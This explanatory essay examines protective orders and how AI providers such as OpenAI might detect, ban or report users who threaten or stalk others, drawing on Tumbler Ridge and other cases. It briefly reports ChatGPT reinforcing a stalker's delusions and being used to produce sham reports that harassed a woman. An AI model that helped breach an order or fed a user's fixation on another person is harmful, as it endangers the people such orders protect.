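# Whether AI assistants should recognize and respect protective orders involving their users

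## What protective orders are and how an assistant learns of one

A protective order is a court order that forbids one person from contacting, approaching, threatening or harassing another. Many people call it a restraining order, and Pennsylvania's main version is called a protection from abuse order, or PFA. The person the order restrains is called the respondent, and the person it keeps safe is called the protected person. Courts grant most of these orders in cases of domestic violence, harassment or stalking, and police can arrest a respondent who violates one.

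People bring up protective orders in conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A man might ask for help with a letter to his ex-wife, whom a judge has ordered him not to contact. A woman might ask what to do about a car that is repeatedly parked outside her house and belongs to someone under an order to stay away. The assistant is the software that writes the replies, and the provider is the company that runs it and can close the user's account or call the police. Whether either should act differently because of the order depends a good deal on what the order forbids and how anyone at the provider could know it is real.

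### The kinds of order

The emergency order is the fastest kind of protective order to get. In California, only a police officer can request one, by calling a judge at any hour, and it lasts at most seven days, according to Root & Rebound's *Different types of domestic violence restraining orders*. The judge needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone is in immediate and present danger. Pennsylvania's emergency order is available when the courts are closed. According to Women's Center & Shelter of Greater Pittsburgh's *Protection From Abuse* (2022), a magisterial district judge can grant it, or a bail commissioner in Philadelphia, and it lasts only until the court's next regular session.

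An ex parte order is a short-term order that a judge grants after hearing only the person who asked for it. Under section 6107 of Pennsylvania's Protection from Abuse Act, titled *Hearings*, the judge must find "immediate and present danger of abuse". A hearing should follow within ten business days, and the order stands until the court changes or ends it after that hearing. California judges work from written declarations and look for reasonable proof of past abuse. The clerk usually sets the full hearing within three weeks, according to WomensLaw's *What types of orders are there?* The California Partnership to End Domestic Violence's *Restraining Order Enforcement Guide* (2025) warns that police cannot enforce a temporary order until someone has handed the papers to the respondent, so a man may know that his ex "got an order" some days before an officer could arrest him for ignoring it.

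A final order follows a hearing at which both sides can speak. The usual standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that abuse is more likely than not. California uses this standard for domestic violence orders, according to Esfandi Law Firm, a defense practice there, and Pennsylvania uses it too. Final orders last up to three years in Pennsylvania, according to the Domestic Violence Implementation Lab's *Interjurisdictional Service in Pennsylvania* (2022), and up to five in California, according to a court form for respondents that Justia reproduces. Courts in both states can extend them. A Pennsylvania respondent may also agree to an order instead of contesting it, in which case no judge has weighed the evidence.

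Domestic violence orders apply only to people in certain relationships, such as spouses, former partners and close relatives. California has a separate civil harassment order against neighbors, coworkers and strangers, which most victims of stalking by a stranger would seek. It requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than preponderance, and lasts three years unless the judge writes another date on the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Harassment Restraining Order After Hearing* (2017). In Pennsylvania, a second statute covers victims of sexual violence whatever the relationship, and minors whom an adult harasses or stalks, but an adult stalked by a stranger generally has to rely on the criminal courts.

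Criminal courts also issue no-contact orders. A California judge can issue one while a case is pending if there is good cause to believe that someone has harmed or intimidated a victim or witness or is likely to. After a conviction, the order can last for years and rests on a crime that the prosecution has proved beyond reasonable doubt or the defendant has admitted. Judges and parole authorities also make no contact a condition of bail, probation and parole, and the victim doesn't have to request any of these orders or conditions.

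In England and Wales, the police apply to a magistrates' court for a stalking protection order under the Stalking Protection Act 2019, so the victim does not have to bring a case. The order can impose requirements on the respondent, such as attending an assessment, as well as prohibitions. A full order lasts at least two years, whereas California and Pennsylvania set a maximum length for their civil orders but no minimum. Victims of domestic abuse can apply to the family court themselves for a non-molestation order under the Family Law Act 1996. Breaching either order is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In Pennsylvania, the usual consequence is arrest and contempt of court, according to Without My Consent's *Pennsylvania*.

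A user who says "there's a restraining order against me" may mean an order that a judge issued at two in the morning on one person's account, or one imposed as part of a sentence after a full trial. Courts sometimes grant orders they should have refused, but some orders are well founded and respondents break them anyway. An assistant that has only the user's statement can't tell which of these situations applies.

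### What an order forbids

Under section 6320 of California's Family Code, which the Ventura County Bar Association (2023) reprints, a judge may prohibit the respondent from attacking, stalking, threatening, harassing, telephoning or impersonating the protected person, coming within a set distance of them, disturbing their peace, or contacting them "either directly or indirectly, by mail or otherwise". Pennsylvania judges can also bar the respondent from the protected person's workplace or school, forbid harassment of relatives, and order the respondent to surrender firearms.

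The no-contact term bars communication, and respondents often misunderstand the word "indirectly" in it. A message passed on by a sister, a note in a child's backpack, and a friendly comment from a new account under another name all count as contact. An email that an assistant sends on the respondent's instructions would also count, because the respondent has made contact regardless of the tool he used. California's term about disturbing the peace goes further. The statute defines it as conduct that destroys the other person's mental or emotional calm, including conduct through third parties and online accounts. A respondent could therefore break an order by sending material to the protected person's mother and employer, even if he never sends it to her.

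Most orders leave some contact lawful. California's standard forms allow peaceful written contact through a lawyer or a process server to deliver court papers, and a judge can add an exception for brief, peaceful messages about visits with children. Criminal courts often allow similar contact. Eisner Gorin LLP's *Criminal Protective Orders* describes "peaceful contact" orders, which judges use to keep a criminal case consistent with the visits a family court has allowed. But some orders have no such exception. In the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Crooks v. Caliboso* (2026), a father appealed a three-year order that barred all contact with his child. A text about Saturday's pickup may therefore be lawful or a crime depending on the order's wording, which an assistant asked to help write the text may never have seen.

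A respondent may tell an assistant that the protected person texted first, or that the two of them are back together, but this usually doesn't change the order. Under California Penal Code section 13710, the terms stay enforceable "notwithstanding the acts of the parties", and only a court can change them, so a couple who want the order lifted can ask the judge. The form on Justia likewise advises respondents to follow the order no matter what, even if the protected person makes contact. The rule exists because consent given out of fear is hard to tell from consent given freely, and because a respondent who could lift an order by getting a friendly text would have a strong reason to seek one. It can still look paternalistic when two adults want to reconcile.

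### Whom an order binds

A protective order binds the respondent. It does not bind the protected person, or ordinarily anyone else except people who help with a breach. Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies a federal injunction to the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and others "in active concert or participation" with any of these, provided they have actual notice of the order. A helper who meets these conditions can be in contempt of court.

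Protective orders nearly always come from state courts. The federal rule does not apply there, but state law is similar. Tennessee's Rule 65.02, *Requisites of Restraining Order or Injunction* (2025), has almost the same wording, and California's case law leads to much the same result. A brother who knows about the order and delivers the respondent's letter anyway is a clear example of someone the law covers. It is harder to determine when a company is covered, and the litigation about companies has mostly concerned websites.

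The Blockowicz family had an injunction requiring two people to take down defamatory posts. The posters ignored it, and so did Ripoff Report, the site hosting the posts. In *Blockowicz v. Williams*, Judge Flaum (2010) held for a federal appeals court that the site was not in active concert with the posters, although it had notice of the injunction. The law firm Holland & Knight (2011) explained in a note that the court did not consider mere inactivity to be aiding and abetting, even though the site could technically delete the posts. The same note describes a Florida court that took the opposite view when Ripoff Report ignored an injunction there.

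California's Supreme Court reached a result closer to *Blockowicz* in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). It struck down an order that Yelp remove a user's reviews, issued in a lawsuit to which Yelp was not a party. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye's opinion relied on Section 230, the federal statute that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of other people's words. Justice Kruger, who cast the deciding vote, started from the older rule about non-parties. In Kruger's view, courts may stop an outsider from acting in concert with the person under an injunction but not from acting independently, and a company that merely fails to step in has not aided anyone.

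A company that keeps supplying a service faces more legal risk. Lexplug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* summarizes a case in which Judge Nathan found that CloudFlare, which helps deliver websites to visitors, was in active concert with the operators of an infringing site because it kept serving the site after learning of the restraining order.

No known ruling applies these rules to an AI assistant whose user is under a protective order, so what follows is inference. A provider that only leaves a respondent's account open resembles Ripoff Report. If the provider knows of the order and its assistant then drafts the forbidden message, the CloudFlare reasoning fits better, because the company's product has helped with the violation. But the rule requires actual notice, and it is doubtful that a sentence typed into a chat that no employee reads gives the company any. General help with wording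 or directions is also a weak form of acting in concert; a shop would not be in contempt for selling a respondent an envelope, for example. Section 230 might protect the provider less well than it protected Yelp, because an assistant composes the words itself, and lawyers disagree about whether the statute covers that.

A plaintiff can avoid most of these questions by suing the provider, which makes it a party. In a San Francisco case from April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and to produce dozens of sham psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's accounts suspended until a hearing on May 6, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) reported. Doe had at some point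 obtained an emergency protective order against the man, who was not a party to the suit. But her lawyers' request rested mainly on OpenAI's own alleged negligence, and they did not have to show that the company had helped anyone break that order.

### How an assistant or provider finds out

Word of an order can arrive by several routes, and they differ a great deal in how much anyone should trust them.

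- The user mentions it. This costs nothing and is often vague. People mix up temporary and final orders, forget the expiry date, or call something a restraining order when it is only a lawyer's letter.
- The user uploads the document, perhaps to ask what it means. A genuine copy has the names, distances, exceptions and dates. It may also be out of date, or unserved, or only a request that no judge has signed. The California Partnership to End Domestic Violence tells protected people to check that their copy is "conformed", meaning that it shows the court has filed it, because police may otherwise hesitate to act on it.
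- The assistant has it in stored memory. Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, so an order that a user mentioned in spring can resurface in autumn, after it has expired. A short note might also lose the detail of which side of the order the user was on.
- Someone sends the provider a notice of abuse, a report that a named user is using the service to harm someone. Doe sent one on November 13, 2025. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), she named the man as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker" and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that the report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more. A notice of this kind goes to the company's staff. Unless they connect it to the account, the assistant goes on replying as before.
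- A court or a party serves papers on the provider. This is the most reliable route and the rarest. Doe's lawyers gave OpenAI both people's identities, so the company knew exactly whose account was at issue.

A provider cannot settle doubts about an order by looking it up. California orders go into a police telecommunications system that law enforcement and approved court staff maintain under the California Code. Local police also keep records so that officers answering a domestic violence call know whether an order exists and what its terms are. Neither source is open to a private company checking on a customer.

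There is also no public national list of protective orders, partly because of federal law. Under 18 U.S.C. 2265(d)(3), part of *Full faith and credit given to protection orders*, a state, tribe or territory may not put information about a protective order on the public internet if that would be likely to reveal the protected person's identity or location. Governments may still share the information through secure registries for enforcement. The ban is fairly narrow. It applies to governments and not companies, it does not seal the paper file at the courthouse, and the Mississippi Attorney General's *2009 Miss. AG LEXIS 198* (2009) interpreted it as a limit on internet publication to the general public. But it does rule out the searchable list of names that a provider would want, with good reason, because a respondent could use that list to find out where the protected person had moved.

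Even with access to the registries, a provider might not be able to tell whether an order involves a user. An order from one state is enforceable in another even if nobody has registered it there, so finding nothing in one state's registry would not prove that no order exists. The provider would also have to match an email address to a legal name, which many people may share.

Courts expect protected people to tell others about the order themselves. The California information sheet *How to Enforce Your Restraining Order*, hosted by Justia, advises them to take copies to school, work and daycare, and to give one to the security officers in their building. A protected person could also send a copy to an AI company, but she would first have to know which assistant the respondent uses.

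### Who is asking, and what they have disclosed

The user who mentions an order may be the respondent, the protected person, or a third party who is worried about one of them. Their questions can look alike. "How do I find out where he lives now?" might come from a protected person who needs an address so that court papers can be served, or from a respondent trying to track down the person the order protects. A respondent may only want to understand the order and comply with it, and an assistant that stops helping when it sees the word "restraining" will fail that person. A protected person may want help recording breaches or preparing for a hearing. The third party is often a relative, such as a sister whose brother has said he is going to his ex's house tonight, but may also be a friend whom the respondent has asked to pass on a message and who does not realize that doing so could be a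 breach. Some people are both respondent and protected person, because courts can grant orders in each direction.

What a user discloses matters as much as who they are. A protective order is evidence that a court once saw reason to keep two people apart, but it is little evidence of what the respondent intends to do now. A stated intention to follow or confront someone is worrying whether or not a court has been involved. If the user acts on it more than once, it may become stalking, a course of unwanted conduct toward a specific person that causes fear or serious distress. Federal law defines a "course of conduct" as two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose. In December 2025, prosecutors in Pennsylvania obtained an indictment against Brett Dadig on charges of stalking at least 11 women in several states. According to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*, ChatGPT reinforced his delusions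 about women during that period.

Fixation is an intense and lasting preoccupation with a specific person, and it may or may not lead to stalking or violence. Someone who writes every night that they cannot stop thinking about a former partner is describing a state of mind. They may be grieving, lonely, or dangerous, and an assistant can seldom tell which from the messages alone. A plan to be outside the former partner's office at six on Friday is much stronger evidence of danger, and if a no-contact order is in force, carrying out the plan even once could be a crime.

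There are four main answers to what should happen next. The provider can leave enforcement to the courts and the police, and keep the conversation private. The assistant can change what it says and does, for instance by refusing to draft a message the order forbids while still explaining how to ask a judge to change the terms. The provider can restrict or close the user's account. Or the provider can warn someone, either by telling the police about the user on its own initiative (a referral) or by contacting the person at risk.

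## What AI companies' rules say about threats, stalking and reporting

An AI provider that wants to act on a threat usually relies on its own rules for users before any court is involved. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has described its rules and its handling of dangerous users in some detail, partly because a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 forced it to. Its usage policies mention neither protective orders nor stalking, although they ban much of what a stalker might ask for. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the companies behind companion chatbots write their own rules, so OpenAI's practice is not an industry standard.

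### What OpenAI forbids

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, 2026, bans the use of the company's services for threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation and violence. It also bans deceit, impersonation and attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization.

These rules cover the more obvious requests. A respondent who asks ChatGPT to work out his ex-wife's new address, work shifts and gym hours is asking it to profile her. Creating a false identity to get past her blocked-callers list would be deceit. If the allegations in the Doe lawsuit are true, the sham psychological reports were harassment and probably defamation. OpenAI could act on any of these requests whether or not a judge had issued an order.

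The rules are much less clear about contact that would be innocent if no court had forbidden it. A man who asks for help with a birthday message to his ex-wife is not threatening or deceiving anyone, and one kind message is hard to call harassment. If he is under a no-contact term, sending it may still be a crime. The closest rule is a ban on "illicit activities", which is broad enough to include breaking a court order, but OpenAI does not explain there what the phrase covers. OpenAI does tell users that its rules are no substitute for legal requirements. That leaves the respondent responsible for obeying the order, without committing OpenAI to doing anything about it. (OpenAI has separate guidance on how its models should reply, which bears on the case for changing what the assistant says.)

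OpenAI does not ban fixation, but it reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". It can therefore close a respondent's account to protect the person he is pursuing, even if she has never used ChatGPT, without first showing that he broke a particular rule. But a protected person can't demand that OpenAI do so.

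OpenAI's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling" could unintentionally affect protected persons. A woman who asks whether her former partner is likely to attack her is asking for something close to such a prediction. The rule probably does not stop ChatGPT from helping if she describes what he has done, such as choking her or waiting outside her work, because the prediction then no longer rests solely on his traits.

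Meta has given itself wider discretion to share information. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a page that compares companies' terms, quotes Meta as reserving the right to share information with "regulators, law enforcement, or others" when it believes this is reasonably necessary to address illegal activity. Breaching a protective order is often illegal even when nobody is in physical danger, so the wording appears to let Meta report breaches that would not meet OpenAI's referral standard, described below. "Others" might include the protected person. As with OpenAI's power to close accounts, though, the wording does not commit Meta to acting.

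### How OpenAI handles a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, describes a process that begins with automated detection. OpenAI analyzes what users write and how they behave with software including classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threats, and reasoning models, which can assess longer passages. It also uses blocklists and hash-matching, a way of recognizing copies of known files.

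A system that looks at one message at a time would miss a lot of stalking, because many of the acts look ordinary on their own. "What time does the yoga studio on Fifth Street close?" is alarming only to someone who knows that the user's ex-girlfriend goes there and has blocked his number. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem and has trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within a long conversation or across several. A specially trained model writes short safety summaries to carry that information forward. ChatGPT can use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The time limit protects privacy, but some stalkers persist for years, so a summary might expire before the next warning sign appears.

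Trained staff then review what the software has flagged, along with the rest of the conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior. They may decide that the user has broken the rules or might commit violence, send the case on for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. If the user has mentioned a protective order, reviewers could consider it as part of this context, but OpenAI hasn't said whether they look for one or how much weight they would give it.

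Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that must search millions of messages and cannot keep pace with the disturbing ones. In its April statement, OpenAI gives no target for how quickly someone should review a possible threat to another person.

Reviewers escalate a limited number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators then assess the overall risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI does not list the criteria, so it is hard to know, for example, whether a history of domestic violence or access to a gun would raise a user's assessed risk.

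If OpenAI finds an offense serious enough for a ban, it aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the decision. Most enforcement stays between the company and the user, and the person the user was writing about would normally have no way of knowing about it.

OpenAI decides separately whether to notify the police, and the threshold is higher than for closing an account. It notifies them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so a user can lose an account over something they wrote without OpenAI telling anyone.

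On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced a milder sanction. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company said the change would begin rolling out within weeks. OpenAI uses "fixating" more narrowly than work on stalking usually does. Someone who writes about a former partner every night but never mentions hurting her would not meet OpenAI's description, even if he is writing from outside her house.

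### Tumbler Ridge

The difference between banning a user and referring them to the police became a public issue after an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case did not involve a protective order, but it is the main reason outsiders know how OpenAI decides whether to call the police.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been having conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time.

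On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school and killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, before killing herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) summarizes this police account from Guardian reporting.

The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting users who return after being banned for violent activity, but it missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. For a protected person, this is as worrying as the missing referral, because a respondent banned by OpenAI has an obvious reason to open another account.

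After Canadian ministers summoned the company's leaders, O'Leary wrote in a letter of February 26 that under OpenAI's revised criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* noted that the Canadian government regarded the original decision as a failure and had threatened to regulate chatbots. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. OpenAI's account of the process, published four days later, did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

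British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. Its most serious allegation, based on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, is that Altman and other leaders overruled members of the safety team who recommended contacting the police. If the whistleblowers are right, a better-worded threshold for referrals would have solved only part of the problem, because the people applying it had reached the right conclusion before leaders overruled them. OpenAI's April statement does not identify who makes the final decision on a referral. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, stresses that no court has tested any of the claims or applied the duty at the center of the case to an AI company.

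Outsiders also have a hard time judging whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable given what they had in June 2025. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chats with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for a separate investigation, and that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

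### What changed about target, means and timing

A complete plan for violence has a target, a means and a time. "I'm going to shoot Anna outside her office on Friday" has all three. "She'll regret getting that restraining order, and I know where she parks" has a target and perhaps a place, but no means or time. A reviewer who waited for all three elements would refer only the first user.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because someone may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. She did not say whether reviewers had previously needed all three. The change gives reviewers more room for judgment, which should help in cases like the second one above, where the user has said enough to frighten most people but hasn't described a plan. It will presumably also lead to more referrals of people who were only venting.

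The looser standard seems to have been in place already when news reports presented it as a promise for the future. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, which would put the start of the revision before the shooting but after Van Rootselaar's account was closed. She did not say whether OpenAI reviewed its earlier bans when it changed the criteria. Such a review might have found the account in time, although any threat in the old chats might not have looked imminent months later.

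OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk for a referral. It described a similar standard in 2025, when Gizmodo reported that human reviewers could alert the police to an imminent threat to others. The April statement kept the flexible approach to target, means and timing. The October announcement added limits on what ChatGPT will discuss but did not give a new threshold for referrals.

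For people with protective orders, that requirement probably matters more than the change in the criteria. Suppose a respondent tells ChatGPT that he will leave flowers on his ex-wife's porch every morning until she talks to him. He has named the target, the means and the time, and carrying out the plan would be a crime if the order bars contact. But he has not described violence, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would count her fear as "harm" that justifies a referral, because its April statement uses "harm" in one sentence and "violence" in the next. If "harm" means violence, which is the more natural reading, much stalking falls below the threshold until the stalker threatens to hurt someone.

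### Whom OpenAI tells

OpenAI says that in some sensitive cases it may contact others "who are best positioned to help". It names the police, the parents of teenage users, and a contact whom an adult user has chosen, but does not mention warning a potential victim.

A case in Florida shows how a warning can still reach the victim. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026. His messages soon turned to rape and murder. He wrote that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her with flowers in her gym's parking lot and shooting her and then himself if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's automated system flagged the chats, staff reviewed them, and the company reported Zhou to the FBI. This account comes from 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting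 by the Palm Beach Post.

The FBI passed two months of chats to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office in May, about six days before the arrest. Officers then checked on the woman at her home. She told them that Zhou had kept contacting her from app-generated numbers after she tried to block him, and she had saved screenshots. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), citing USA Today, reports that Zhou pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking and two other felonies. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and put him on eight years' probation, with a ban on contacting her.

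The case went about as well as a referral can. The police found a second source of evidence on the woman's phone, and she got a court order without having to request it. But the warning depended on two agencies passing it on promptly, and on Zhou describing a murder in unusual detail, which many stalkers would not do.

OpenAI's system for people at risk of suicide involves friends and family more directly. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that began rolling out on May 7, 2026. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. A small team then aims to review the situation in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying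 that self-harm has come up and encouraging them to check in. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

Trusted Contact does not cover danger to other people. Zhou planned to kill his ex-girlfriend and then himself, but a friend he had nominated would have heard only about the suicide risk. Even if the feature did cover danger to others, it would be a poor way to warn a victim, because the user chooses who receives the message and can remove them at any time.

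OpenAI's contact feature could even cause trouble under a protective order. If a respondent nominated the protected person, OpenAI would send her an invitation to act as his contact, which looks like the kind of indirect contact many orders forbid. Someone who accepted the role before the relationship ended might later receive an alert that her former partner is thinking about suicide, and some abusers use threats of suicide to pull a partner back. She can remove herself from the role at any time, but only if she remembers accepting it. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any check for these situations.

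Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts about a danger to others in one situation, when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. It is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. An adult respondent has no linked parent, or anyone in a similar role, to receive an alert.

People outside ChatGPT can also report misuse to OpenAI, which says it provides a simple way to do so. The April statement describes how OpenAI responds to what its own software detects, but it doesn't explain what happens to a report from a victim, such as Jane Doe's notice of abuse. That is a serious omission, because the victim may be the only person who can tell OpenAI that an order exists, that the user has broken it, and that she is the "friend" he keeps asking about.

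### What the published figures count

OpenAI publishes figures every six months on how often governments request information from it. These figures do not include referrals. One case can involve both a referral and a request, for example if OpenAI reports a user to the police and detectives later return with a search warrant for the rest of the chats.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
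|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The newest row comes from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the older rows from OpenAI's reports on 2024 and 2025. A non-content request is typically a subpoena for a user's name, email address or payment details. A content request, such as a search warrant, seeks what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT replied. In an emergency request, the police ask for data without the usual legal process because someone may be killed or seriously injured. OpenAI reports national security requests separately, in broad ranges.

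The total rose from 71 requests in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, probably because ChatGPT grew and detectives learned to ask for its data. The increase is not evidence that users have become more dangerous. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. It doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing for the other nine. Some may have been poorly justified or even fraudulent, but police looking for a respondent who has just threatened someone would want to know why those requests failed.

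A protected person cannot use this route herself. OpenAI's (2026) policy on these requests is only for government agencies and excludes users and the parties to civil and criminal cases. If she wants a respondent's chats as proof that he broke the order, she has to persuade the police to request them or try to obtain them through a court case.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of the year. This may have been the first count it released, since it gave no earlier figure for comparison. The total is a little over two a day, from a service that O'Leary described as having hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI sent far more reports about child sexual abuse, 126,597 in the first half of 2026, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

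A count of over 200 referrals is not enough to tell whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not reveal which agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories in support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

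The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. The chats the sheriff's office received in the Zhou case also lacked the replies. Without them, an investigator may find it hard to tell whether a user was planning something, writing fiction, or following the assistant's lead.

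OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymized examples and what the company calls relevant data. OpenAI has not committed to including the number of account bans or a breakdown of referrals, so the reports may not show how many referrals involved a threat to a former partner, or whether anyone warned that person.

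## The case for leaving enforcement to the courts and keeping chats private

A protective order binds the respondent, who answers to a court if he breaks it. People who want to leave enforcement to the courts can believe that breaches matter a great deal and still think an AI company is badly placed to deal with them.

Suppose a respondent tells an assistant that he texted his ex-wife last night about their son. A police officer can look up the order, confirm that he was served, see whether it allows messages about visits, and ask his ex-wife what the text said. A judge can hear both of them, decide whether he broke the order, and tighten its terms, send him to jail or let the matter go. The assistant's provider has only his version and can't question his ex-wife. If its employees misjudge him, he has no hearing at which to contest their decision.

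When the courts handle enforcement, the protected person also has some control over what happens. She usually decides whether to report a breach, and she may have reasons to wait, such as a custody agreement she doesn't want to upset or a fear that the restrained person will retaliate. A company that reports the breach itself makes that decision for her, probably without speaking to her.

### Transparency instead of police reporting

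After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to tell the police about more of its users. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed them in a newspaper column. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that a government can make companies answer for what their chatbots tell people, for instance about suicide or medicine, without making them watch what people tell the chatbots and report more of it. A reporting rule with a low threshold would expose harmless users to police investigations. It would also be hard to confine to chatbots, since technology companies handle emails, text messages and documents too.

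Geist would instead require companies to publish their standards for banning and reporting users, along with yearly totals of what they disclose to the police. The public could then judge whether a company's standards were sound and whether it followed them. If the standards proved too strict, the government could write uniform ones.

In a second article, *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) compares a chat to a search query or an email. An earlier Canadian bill on online harms exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. Its purpose was to stop harmful posts from reaching large audiences, and a chat has no audience. This reasoning works well for hate speech but is weaker for stalking, where a message can do harm by reaching one person. An assistant may also help write the message, which an email service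 doesn't do.

Canada's government has largely taken Geist's advice. Its new proposal, Bill C-34, does not require AI companies to report anyone. According to *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), companies would have to disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police, how many notifications they make and in what circumstances. A review after five years would consider whether to make reporting compulsory. A chatbot would also have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct that user to a crisis service staffed by people. A parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on the bill in early December, when Geist published his testimony in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026).

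Disclosure of this kind would put OpenAI's count of referrals in context. Executives might also find it harder to overrule their own safety staff, as British Columbia alleges OpenAI's leaders did. But a careful stalker could learn from published criteria what to leave out of his messages, and a protected person gains little from knowing a company's threshold if the man pursuing her falls just below it.

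The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself, sued OpenAI. The company then announced its policy of referring imminent threats against others to the police. In 2025, the technology blog Techdirt saw this as a predictable result of the demand to hold OpenAI liable. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to monitor and report more, because that shifts the risk to someone else, but being sued does not improve its judgment about who is dangerous. Techdirt also doubted that OpenAI's staff would know when a police visit might get a suicidal person killed.

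The point about incentives also applies to protective orders. If a victim can sue a company for staying silent and a wrongly reported user can't sue it for speaking, the company will report too much. Techdirt's other main argument is that people have agency and companies should not be held responsible for every choice their users make. This applies less well to protective orders, because the person at risk in a suicide case is the user, while a respondent who goes to his ex-wife's house puts her at risk without her consent. Better mental health care, Techdirt's preferred remedy, might help him eventually without making her safer in the meantime.

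### Whether people would stop confiding

People tell assistants things they might not tell a friend. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that stressed parents are especially likely to confide family struggles in chatbots. Someone just served with a protective order may have nobody else to talk to about it, and many protected people cannot ask for help without describing violence. Both may keep quiet if they expect the company running the assistant to call the police.

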